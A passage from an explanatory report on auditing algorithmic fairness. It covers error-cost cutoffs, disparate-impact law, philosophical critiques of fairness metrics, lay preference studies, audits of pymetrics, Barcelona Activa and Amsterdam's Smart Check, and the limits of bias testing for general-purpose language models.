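How bad each kind of error is also determines where the cutoff should be. If missing a reoffender is k times as bad as flagging a harmless person, a court that wants to minimize total harm should flag everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of k from 2.6 to upwards of 15, which put the cutoff anywhere from 28% down to about 6%. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is twice as bad as releasing a dangerous one has a k of 0.5 and a cutoff of 67%. An auditor can't discover the right value of k by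 testing the model. In bail decisions, it depends on how much weight to give defendants' liberty relative to the safety of possible victims. The table's last column covers only the defendants.

### Discrimination law as a procedure

US employment law handles unequal effects through a sequence of arguments, which Congress wrote into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact, meaning that it puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. A low impact ratio is one kind of evidence for this.
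2. The employer can respond by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

In the earlier example of the hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6, the employer might show that the people the tool recommends do better at the job. The plaintiff might then point to the version retrained on sales figures, which selects 42% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 0.84. If that version picks good workers about as well and the employer refuses to use it, the plaintiff should win. If it picks much worse workers, the employer may lawfully keep the original tool, even though its ratio is still 0.6.

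Similarly, European Union law prohibits a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Technical papers often reduce all this to a pass mark. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) describes 0.8 as the ratio at which US law considers a system fair enough. A developer who believed that might stop looking for a better model at 0.81, although a ratio above 0.8 can still count against the employer.

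The law also restricts what an employer can do about a disparity. The 1991 amendments forbid different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out the simplest way of equalising error rates in hiring. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion shows that the procedure itself is also in dispute.

A procedure like this suits a contested concept because the parties can argue about a test's purpose and the alternatives before anyone decides what the number means. Selbst and colleagues want the same opportunity for dispute when they warn against the formalism trap. But someone has to bring a case first, and a rejected applicant rarely has the data to do so.

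### Metrics that may not measure fairness

Some philosophers question whether fairness requires satisfying every measure in the COMPAS dispute. If it did not require equal false positive rates, for example, a score could have unequal rates without wronging anybody, and the impossibility results would be less troubling.

Brian Hedden makes this argument with coins in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Each person in two rooms holds a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and a predictor reads the label and forecasts heads if the chance is above 50%. Suppose room A has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while room B has ten with 60% and ten with 40%. On average, each room produces ten heads and ten tails, so the base rates are equal. But the predictor wrongly forecasts heads for one of the ten coins that land tails in room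 A and four of the ten in room B. Its precision also differs, at 90% in room A and 60% in room B.

The predictor uses the best possible evidence about each coin and ignores which room the coin is in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone in room B. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates or equal precision. Of the common statistical criteria he examines, only calibration within groups could still be a requirement.

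Robert Long argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. One reason to doubt that measure is that it depends on who else is in the group. Suppose that police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people on trivial charges, and that COMPAS had correctly rated all of them as low risk. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45% to 29%, close to the rate for white defendants. The needless arrests would have made COMPAS look much fairer without helping any of the 805 Black defendants it wrongly flagged.

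Deborah Hellman instead criticizes predictive parity. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that it concerns what we should believe about people, whereas fairness concerns how we should treat them. She gives more weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it can indicate how a decision-maker balances the harms of the two errors for each group. She thinks a ratio that differs between groups suggests unfairness but doesn't prove it. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.5 among Black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants. In the invented example with false positive rates of 40% and 17%, it is exactly 1 in both groups. Hellman's test would therefore raise a concern about COMPAS but not about the invented score, even though both have very unequal false positive rates.

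The coin example shows that a gap in error rates isn't always unfair. It helps less in judging a real risk score, because coins have no history of discrimination and predictions about them don't affect whether anyone is jailed. The predictor in the example also knows each coin's true chance of landing heads, whereas COMPAS estimates the chance of an arrest. Hedden limits his claim to predictions and accepts that people may use a fair prediction unfairly. An auditor could agree with him and still treat a large gap as a reason to examine the labels and the decisions that follow.

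### What people choose when someone asks them

If neither mathematics nor philosophy determines which measure to use, the people a system affects might have a claim to choose it. Luo, Nakao and colleagues tested whether they could make that choice. They recruited 18 people with no background in AI and showed them a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 German loan records. Each participant spent an hour with an interactive tool that explained eight metrics with charts and individual cases, then ranked their top three.

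Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, which compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as job or savings. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same if someone's sex or age were different. Five chose consistency, which requires similar people to get similar decisions. Two of the 18 ranked these last two metrics equal first. Nobody put equal selection rates first, although fairness researchers use that metric more than any other. Of the measures at the centre of the COMPAS dispute, one person put equal error rates first and nobody put predictive parity first.

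Participants also disagreed about how much inequality to allow. The largest gap they would accept between groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points, with an average of about 9. Only one pair of participants set the same limits for every type of metric.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues then put people with different preferences into three teams and asked each team for a unanimous choice. One team narrowed the options to two metrics by voting, then split three against three. In another, everyone explained their ranking, but nobody changed their mind. In the third, two people dominated the debate. All three teams eventually compromised by combining conditional statistical parity, a group metric, with at least one individual metric, though they differed on which should come first. One participant suggested using the group metric routinely and the individual one when someone complained.

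This shows that lay people can agree, but the agreement may only postpone the conflict, because a model can pass one of the combined metrics and fail another. One participant also raised a serious objection to the most popular choice, which compares only people with similar records. Credit history and employment vary with age, so this comparison can hide a disadvantage that comes from age. Economists call such variables "bad controls" and warn against adjusting for them for the same reason.

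In a later study, people could design their own criteria. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, worked with another 18 people on the same credit data, for about 95 minutes each. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them, and then turned this into something measurable with help from a researcher and a prototype tool. They produced 47 criteria:

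| How participants made the criterion | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| Used one existing metric | 15 |
| Combined existing metrics | 8 |
| Invented a new measure of outcomes | 6 |
| Set rules for how the model uses information | 18 |

The most common type of criterion concerned how the model reaches a decision, which no comparison of outcomes can measure. One person wanted the model to ignore sex, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Another would allow sex and age as inputs only if they had no influence, and wanted credit history to count most. Participants also wanted to protect groups that the law does not. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, 13 applied it to an unprotected trait, such as unskilled work.

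Both studies were small, recruited some participants through a university, and covered only credit. They can show that preferences vary, but not how common each preference is in the population.

### Whose preferences count

Larger surveys can measure how far the people affected differ from everyone else. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about speed and wrongful rejections rather than fairness metrics. Participants saw a series of AI systems that would decide benefit claims some weeks faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people. For each, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

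In a representative US sample of 987 people, about a fifth of whom received benefits, participants accepted an average increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved. But claimants were 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, on the 100-point scale. In a British sample of 1,462, split almost evenly between people who did and did not receive Universal Credit, the difference was 5.7 points. The gaps are modest, but a survey of the general public would largely hide them because most respondents don't claim benefits.

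Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the US sample and 4.2 points in the British sample, where they earned a small payment for each accurate guess. British claimants' guesses about everyone else were off by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, did not noticeably improve anyone's accuracy.

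In a third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave slightly less weight to errors than other people did, and only about half as much weight to speed. This suggests that claimants were not more worried than others about wrongful rejections, and that an official who assumed they wanted a quick decision above all would have misjudged them.

Telling British participants that claimants could appeal to a human had no statistically significant effect on the participants' preferences. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) connects the findings to Smart Check, a system that Amsterdam piloted to detect welfare fraud. The city suspended Smart Check after critics objected that it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents.

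### Whether people understand the measures

People may choose different metrics because they want different things or because some of them misunderstood the options. Luo, Nakao and colleagues didn't test comprehension, and eight of their 18 participants found the tool mentally demanding.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They built a dashboard with human-resources specialists and tried it on 70 people, half of them working in human resources and half looking for a job. The dashboard used the impact ratio and three other metrics to show how a system recommended vacancies to 10,000 invented candidates. The researchers had built disadvantages for women and older candidates, among others, into the data, so they knew the right answers.

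Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the worst-off group for a trait of their choice. Another 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming the trait, such as gender, instead of the group. Yet the median score on a test of understanding was only 39.6% before participants used the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards. Participants who understood more were no better at finding the worst-off group, but those who spent longer on the task did better. The dashboard displayed the lowest scores prominently, so a participant could find the right group without knowing what the scores measured.

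Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the dashboard. Those already familiar with fairness metrics felt they understood it much better, but scored little or no better on the test. Human-resources staff did no better than job seekers.

Someone could understand the impact ratio well and still score low on the test, because questions involving the dashboard's own combined score, a weighted mixture of the four metrics, carried 72% of the marks, while those that explicitly asked for definitions of metrics carried 16%. The metrics can confuse specialists too. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues cite the belief that a high impact ratio means a fair system as an example of a misunderstanding and say that a high ratio indicates the opposite, but by their own definition it is a low ratio that suggests unfairness.

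In the study where participants designed their own criteria, by contrast, the average score on a ten-question quiz was 88.9 out of 100. The two results aren't directly comparable. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which people can answer by recognition or guesswork, and a researcher had helped each participant throughout. Most questions on the dashboard test were open-ended, and participants worked alone online. Still, the quiz suggests that people can learn the basic ideas in an hour and a half with help. These participants went on to produce very different criteria, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. The benefits surveys support this conclusion, because a week's wait and a wrongful rejection are easy to understand, and claimants' answers still differed from other people's.

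Some preferences mix a value with a factual belief. "The bank should not consider my sex" expresses a value, which no experiment could refute. But someone might also believe that if the bank doesn't record their sex, its decisions will treat women fairly, and that prediction can be false. Gillis and colleagues found that hiding gender from a model can leave a prejudiced decision-maker's beliefs uncorrected. Such evidence might change the mind of someone who cares about the results, but not of someone who objects to any use of the information. An auditor who asks people for their criteria should therefore find out whether they mean the value or the prediction.

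Verheyden and colleagues propose giving more weight to the opinions of people who pass a comprehension check. That would keep confidently mistaken people from swaying a group discussion, but it could also silence people who know from experience how a wrongful rejection harms someone and are bad at statistics. The benefits surveys suggest that asking about consequences instead of formulas could avoid this problem. A court could ask defendants, victims and other residents how many harmless people it should be willing to jail to prevent one serious crime. An answer of two implies a k of 2 and a cutoff of 33%, and a statistician can work that out without asking anyone to choose between predictive parity and equal false positive rates.

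## Whether a wider boundary changes an audit's verdict

Auditing beyond the model would matter little if it led to the same conclusions as auditing the model alone. Few deployed systems have been audited both ways. Three that come close are a commercial screening tool, a public employment agency in Barcelona and a welfare model in Amsterdam.

### One vendor, hundreds of jobs

The screening tool belongs to pymetrics, which asks job applicants to play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5.

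In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) promises to remove bias from every algorithm before a client uses it and to keep checking afterwards. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), whose paid audit drew an open letter, had examined part of that promise. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, they found that during training the company had constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers also pooled results across all its clients and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

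*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined the recommendations one job at a time. The researchers obtained records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit or veto the research.

When they pooled all the applications, they got the same reassuring result as the company. They then tested each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, counting adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

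| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Pooling hides these gaps because it averages them with positions where the groups do equally well. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each of two jobs. For one job, the model recommends 45% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones, a ratio of 0.75. For the other, it recommends half of each group. The pooled rates are 47.5% and 55%, a ratio of 0.86, which hides the first job's failure. Even grouping the real positions by type of occupation hid the problem everywhere except in architecture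 and engineering.

By the corrected count, about 26% of applications from Black people (39,986) went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

The 2021 audit could easily have missed this. If 10.6% of positions fail the test, seven chosen at random will all pass about 46% of the time. Wilson and colleagues also examined how the company trained its models, but a model that treats groups evenly in the training data may not do so when different people apply. According to the white paper, the applicant pool can have a large effect.

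Bommasani and colleagues reached a different verdict using the same kind of output that the company had used, plus a record of which job each application was for. They didn't interview anyone or study what happened in job interviews. Splitting results in this way, called disaggregation, doesn't always make a system look worse. At Berkeley, splitting the admissions figures by department removed most of the apparent disadvantage to women. The right unit is the one at which someone makes the decision. For hiring, that is the job, which is also the unit in the US guidelines.

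### Luck, and the people who did not state their race

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some apparent gaps by chance. If none of the 772 positions had a real gap, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 39 false alarms, although also requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the findings on average.

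1. For each position, calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model really treated the two groups alike.
2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest. If there are m positions, the limit for the p-value ranked k is 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit. Count that position, and every position ranked before it, as a finding.

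For example, five positions with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30 would have limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count as significant. The fourth would have been significant if tested alone, because 0.045 is below 0.05, but it exceeds its limit of 0.04.

In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, of which perhaps four are false alarms. The corrected figure better measures how common the problem is. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. Their suggestion is reasonable when a rejected applicant complains about one job, but an agency that scanned hundreds of positions and pursued the worst-looking ones would need the correction too.

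Missing data are a larger problem. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, in part because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated the harm, because they could not count affected people who gave no race and had to leave out positions with too few answers about race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction, because applicants who state their race may perform differently from those who don't.

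Auditors have begun to look for ways around such gaps. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that searches for bias without demographic data. Its developers tried it on the algorithm that DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, used to select students for checks. Such a tool can flag people whom a system treats unusually, but someone still has to find out who they are.

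The results also have limited legal meaning. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, and more than half gave no country, so a US standard and US racial categories may not apply to many of them. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent evidence of how well the models predict performance, or of whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory ones. Both would matter if an employer had to defend a low ratio in court.

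### Rejection by every employer

An audit of a single employer cannot show that the same people are being rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues could look for this because their records linked each applicant's results across employers.

On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If decisions at that rate were unrelated to one another, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, but 10% were. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.02% expected from the same calculation. This comparison is rough because some positions have much higher rejection rates than others. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and repeated rejection was still significantly more common than under that baseline.

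Part of the reason is that the company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any other application within 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so a person could apply to two employers and get the same score from the same model. But this happened to few people, and most of the excess came from different models that gave similar scores to the same results.

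Some of the excess in repeated rejections may come from the applicants themselves. Someone who would do badly in many jobs might get many rejections even from employers who judge independently, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability. They compared their results with data from Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented CVs to 108 large US firms, and found no excess of repeated rejection in that data. But Kline, Rose and Walters had designed their CVs to be equally appealing, so there was less reason for the same ones to be rejected repeatedly. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from employers sharing a vendor.

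A simulation makes one explanation less likely, that some applicants would fail every model. Bommasani and colleagues had 495 models assess 939 applicants, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. In a more realistic version, people applied only to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had already tried. They would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. People in the data applied to an average of 1.24 positions.

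This finding needed a wider boundary, drawn around a market instead of a tool or an employer, and it came entirely from counting. The boundary left out the last step, how hiring managers used the recommendations, which Bommasani and colleagues don't know. They assume that a person the model rejects is very unlikely to get the job, since a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and nobody could read them all.

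### Seven stages in Barcelona

The audit in *Applied and Filtered* follows candidates through more of the process. Gemma Galdón-Clavell of the audit firm Eticas studied Barcelona Activa, a city agency that uses a search platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. She had about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. She divided the agency's work into seven stages and noted what an auditor could not find out about each.

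| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Any procedure for reviewing its requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to one analyst | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | A record of the keywords |
| 4 | The analyst searches the platform | The platform's matching and ranking rules |
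| 5 | The platform returns a set of profiles | A record of whom it left out |
| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist | Reasons for including or excluding anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic data on the outcome |

The process as a whole looks fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. This result is uncertain because the agency did not systematically collect information on what employers did with its shortlists.

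The shortlisting rates look different once the records are split by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women fell below the four-fifths mark in mid-salary and full-time jobs, but not in low-paid or part-time ones. They were also matched to lower-paid vacancies to begin with. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women's matches and €17,639 for men's. This gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because women work in worse-paid sectors.

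In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlists. That implies a ratio of about 0.46 between women's and men's shortlisting rates, far worse than any ratio in the table. In healthcare, where women were already the majority, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points.

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force, but the agency's records contain effectively none. An impact ratio compares success rates between groups in the data, so it cannot reveal that a group is missing. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with an official labour survey. The audit could not establish whether older people had not registered, analysts or employers had excluded them, or someone had removed them when preparing the dataset.

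### Whether a New York audit would have passed it

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. She bases this on the near-equal shares of women among registered and hired candidates, but a New York auditor would not compare those shares. The city's rule concerns the tool's own selections. The closest stage in these records is shortlisting, which also includes the analyst's judgement.

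At that stage an annual audit might well have raised a concern. In 2017, about 18% of candidates reached a shortlist, and the rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. If the rates were roughly 21% and 15%, the ratio of women's rate to men's was about 0.7. Pooling all five years would probably have hidden the gap, since the pooled ratio was 0.87 or higher in three of the four age groups and just under 0.8 in the other.

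New York also sets no pass mark, so its auditors publish ratios without declaring a system fair. They would have needed candidates' race or ethnicity, but the agency's data contained only country of origin. The argument is right on the narrower point that a compliant audit could have omitted most of what the Barcelona audit found, because New York does not require auditors to split the figures by salary, hours or age.

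By 2022 the 2017 gap had narrowed to 1.3 points, although the agency documented no deliberate change. Shortlisting rates had also fallen by half, to about 9%, which alone would have reduced the gap to roughly 3.3 points. The ratio must therefore have improved too, from about 0.7 to about 0.87. The data can't show whether women were being treated more fairly or the mix of people and vacancies had changed. Either way, a single audit would have given a misleading picture of the five years. Galdón-Clavell wants organisations to monitor such figures continuously, with independent audits as an additional check.

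### What the Barcelona figures can't explain

The audit measured differences in outcomes without establishing their cause. It had no data on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so it could not compare equally suitable women and men. It also could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates. An employer's experience requirement, an analyst's choice of keyword and the platform's ranking could each produce a ratio of 0.758.

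Some of the numbers also need careful interpretation. Gender is missing from 24% of the records. Men's shortlisting rate in every salary band is lower than their overall rate of 11.89%, which is possible only if many records have no salary and men in those records were shortlisted at a higher rate. One candidate can appear in many records, so a significance test that treats each record as a separate person will overstate how certain the result is.

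The evidence is weakest for the smallest groups. Analysts shortlisted ten of the 285 non-binary candidates, or 3.51%, less than a third of men's rate. The audit reports that the agency forwarded none of them to employers. But it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates. At that rate, the expected number out of 285 is one or two, so zero could easily be chance. Galdón-Clavell treats the results for this group as indicative only.

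### Amsterdam's model before and after correction

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. More than half of their investigations found nothing wrong, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people and make fewer mistakes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender or nationality.

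For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, reporters obtained the code through a public records request and designed tests that the city ran on its own records. The city returned only totals because of data protection law. The original model gave these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
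| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the measures give conflicting results. By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged.

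The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave investigations that had found a problem less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one, and it did the opposite for investigations that had found nothing. The retrained model relied less on characteristics associated with a non-Western background, and the gap almost vanished.

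Other gaps remained. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and they did even worse after the change. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table also grew. An auditor who checked only the city's chosen measure, and only for nationality, would have reported success.

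*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines such side effects in simulations. It concludes that reweighting may work where two groups should get positive predictions at the same rate, and where the model gives one group too many and the other too few. In other conditions it can do harm that parity metrics don't show, mostly to small groups in which the predicted trait is more common. The paper advises developers to compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting. That check would have detected the problem for parents if parents had been tested as a group.

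### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

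The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reporters' version is more credible on performance because they published the underlying totals, although they found that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

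"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the findings on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Women would then have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.93 to 1.62, so chance could explain the difference. The true counts may have given a narrower or wider interval.

Nobody has established why the direction changed. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cutoff that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of the people they deal with. A higher cutoff could have fixed the excess, but the low cutoff does not explain the change in direction. The earlier tests also used applications from 2021 and early 2022, and the people applying in 2023 may have been different.

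Whatever the cause, the test results did not hold in the live system. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry for the disused model, still includes the city's statement that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What only documents and conversations showed

In these three cases, most of the changed verdicts came from counting in more detail or at a later point. These counts showed the failing positions at pymetrics, the full-time gap in Barcelona and the reversal in Amsterdam. Other findings came from asking people what they did and what they wanted.

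In Barcelona, the review of the agency's procedures showed that TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and that nobody records whether they do. Analysts could use these filters to exclude women or older people, though the review doesn't prove that anyone did. The agency should start recording when analysts use them. No breakdown of the shortlists would have revealed the filters or the missing records.

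In Amsterdam, the most important objections came from the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented the project, including an analysis of its bias, to the council in late 2021. The council advised the city to stop in March 2022, two months before a test run revealed heavy bias against migrants and men.

The council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud, and the developers removed some of these from the model. Its other objections were harder to address. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it thought there was too little transparency and democratic control. These objections would also have applied to a model with identical error rates for every group.

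Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to approve the model. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said everyone on the council had opposed it. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and hadn't applied. These advocates objected to the model's goal, which the city's bias tests did not examine.

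The council could not have known how the model would behave in live use, and its members did not predict that the bias would change direction. The city went ahead with the pilot despite the council's advice. The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. The city estimated that the work cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

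Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023. De Koning had hoped for another 12 months of testing, but conceded that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. That uncertainty decided the matter for Groot Wassink, who required evidence that the model did not discriminate before it could continue. This is the opposite of the default Narayanan criticises.

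He did not hold the caseworkers to the same standard. While developing the model, the city had measured their decisions and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Stopping the pilot meant returning to the caseworkers' process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back was also a choice. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said that the council had always thought so.

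In a 2024 letter to the city council, published as Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not fully prevent bias, because everyone has biases. He announced a trial in which investigators would check randomly chosen cases as well as suspicious ones. If investigators check only suspicious cases, nobody learns how many errors the others contain, and a group that attracts more suspicion will seem to make more errors. Random checks would let the city estimate the true error rate in each group and compare it with how often caseworkers suspect that group.

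## Whether bias tests carry over to general-purpose language models

Amsterdam built Smart Check for one kind of decision, and pymetrics trains a separate model for each job. General-purpose language models, such as GPT and Claude, have many uses. One customer might use a model to rank job applicants, another to write bedtime stories and a third to draft emails. This makes group metrics hard to apply. For example, an auditor can't calculate an impact ratio for bedtime stories, because they involve no set of people to compare, no decision about each person and no outcome that counts as favourable.

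Even when a model is used to make decisions, its developer can't truthfully publish a single impact ratio for it, because the ratio depends on who applies. Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants with a degree and 30% of those without, regardless of group. In a city where half of each group have degrees, it recommends 45% of both groups, and the impact ratio is 1.0. In a city where 80% of group A and 20% of group B have degrees, the same model recommends 54% of group A and 36% of group B, a ratio of 0.67.

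### The argument that no general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that the standard fairness frameworks either make no sense for large language models (LLMs) or are unworkable in practice. The mix of populations and uses is only one of their reasons.

One framework requires developers to keep sensitive traits out of a model's inputs. A lender can do this by deleting the gender column from a table, but developers of language models can't remove gender or nationality from billions of sentences. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice's trip to South America was easy because she grew up in Portugal. Removing Portugal would lose the point that Alice could speak the language in Brazil. Models can also infer a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary posts. And a trait that should not affect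 a loan may be essential elsewhere, as pregnancy is in medical advice, so removing every trait that is sensitive in some use would make a model nearly useless.

Another framework, from research on search engines, requires exposure to be distributed fairly among content producers. An auditor could apply this by checking how often a chatbot recommends each coffee shop in San Francisco. But if someone asks how people roast coffee beans, the chatbot may answer from several websites without sending visitors to any of them, so the sites' exposure is equal only because it is zero.

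Products that chain models together are also hard to test for bias, since models that are fair on their own can be unfair in combination. In February 2024, Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of people in images even when users asked for historical scenes in which nearly everyone was a white man. Outsiders struggled to tell how the text model's handling of the requests had affected the images.

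"Impossibility" is too strong a word for most of this. Anthis and colleagues say they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that nobody knows how close real systems could come to satisfying the metrics. They argue convincingly against certifying a model as fair in general, much as the portability trap is a reason not to move a tool between courts. But an auditor can still measure how one employer's screening tool affects that employer's applicants.

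Anthis and colleagues recommend such context-specific tests. They also want developers to share how people use their models, because outsiders otherwise have to guess which uses to test. Since nobody could study every use by hand, they suggest having AI models help write and grade the tests, with guidance from the people affected. They admit that a model that grades other models may have the same blind spots.

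### Short tests and realistic tasks

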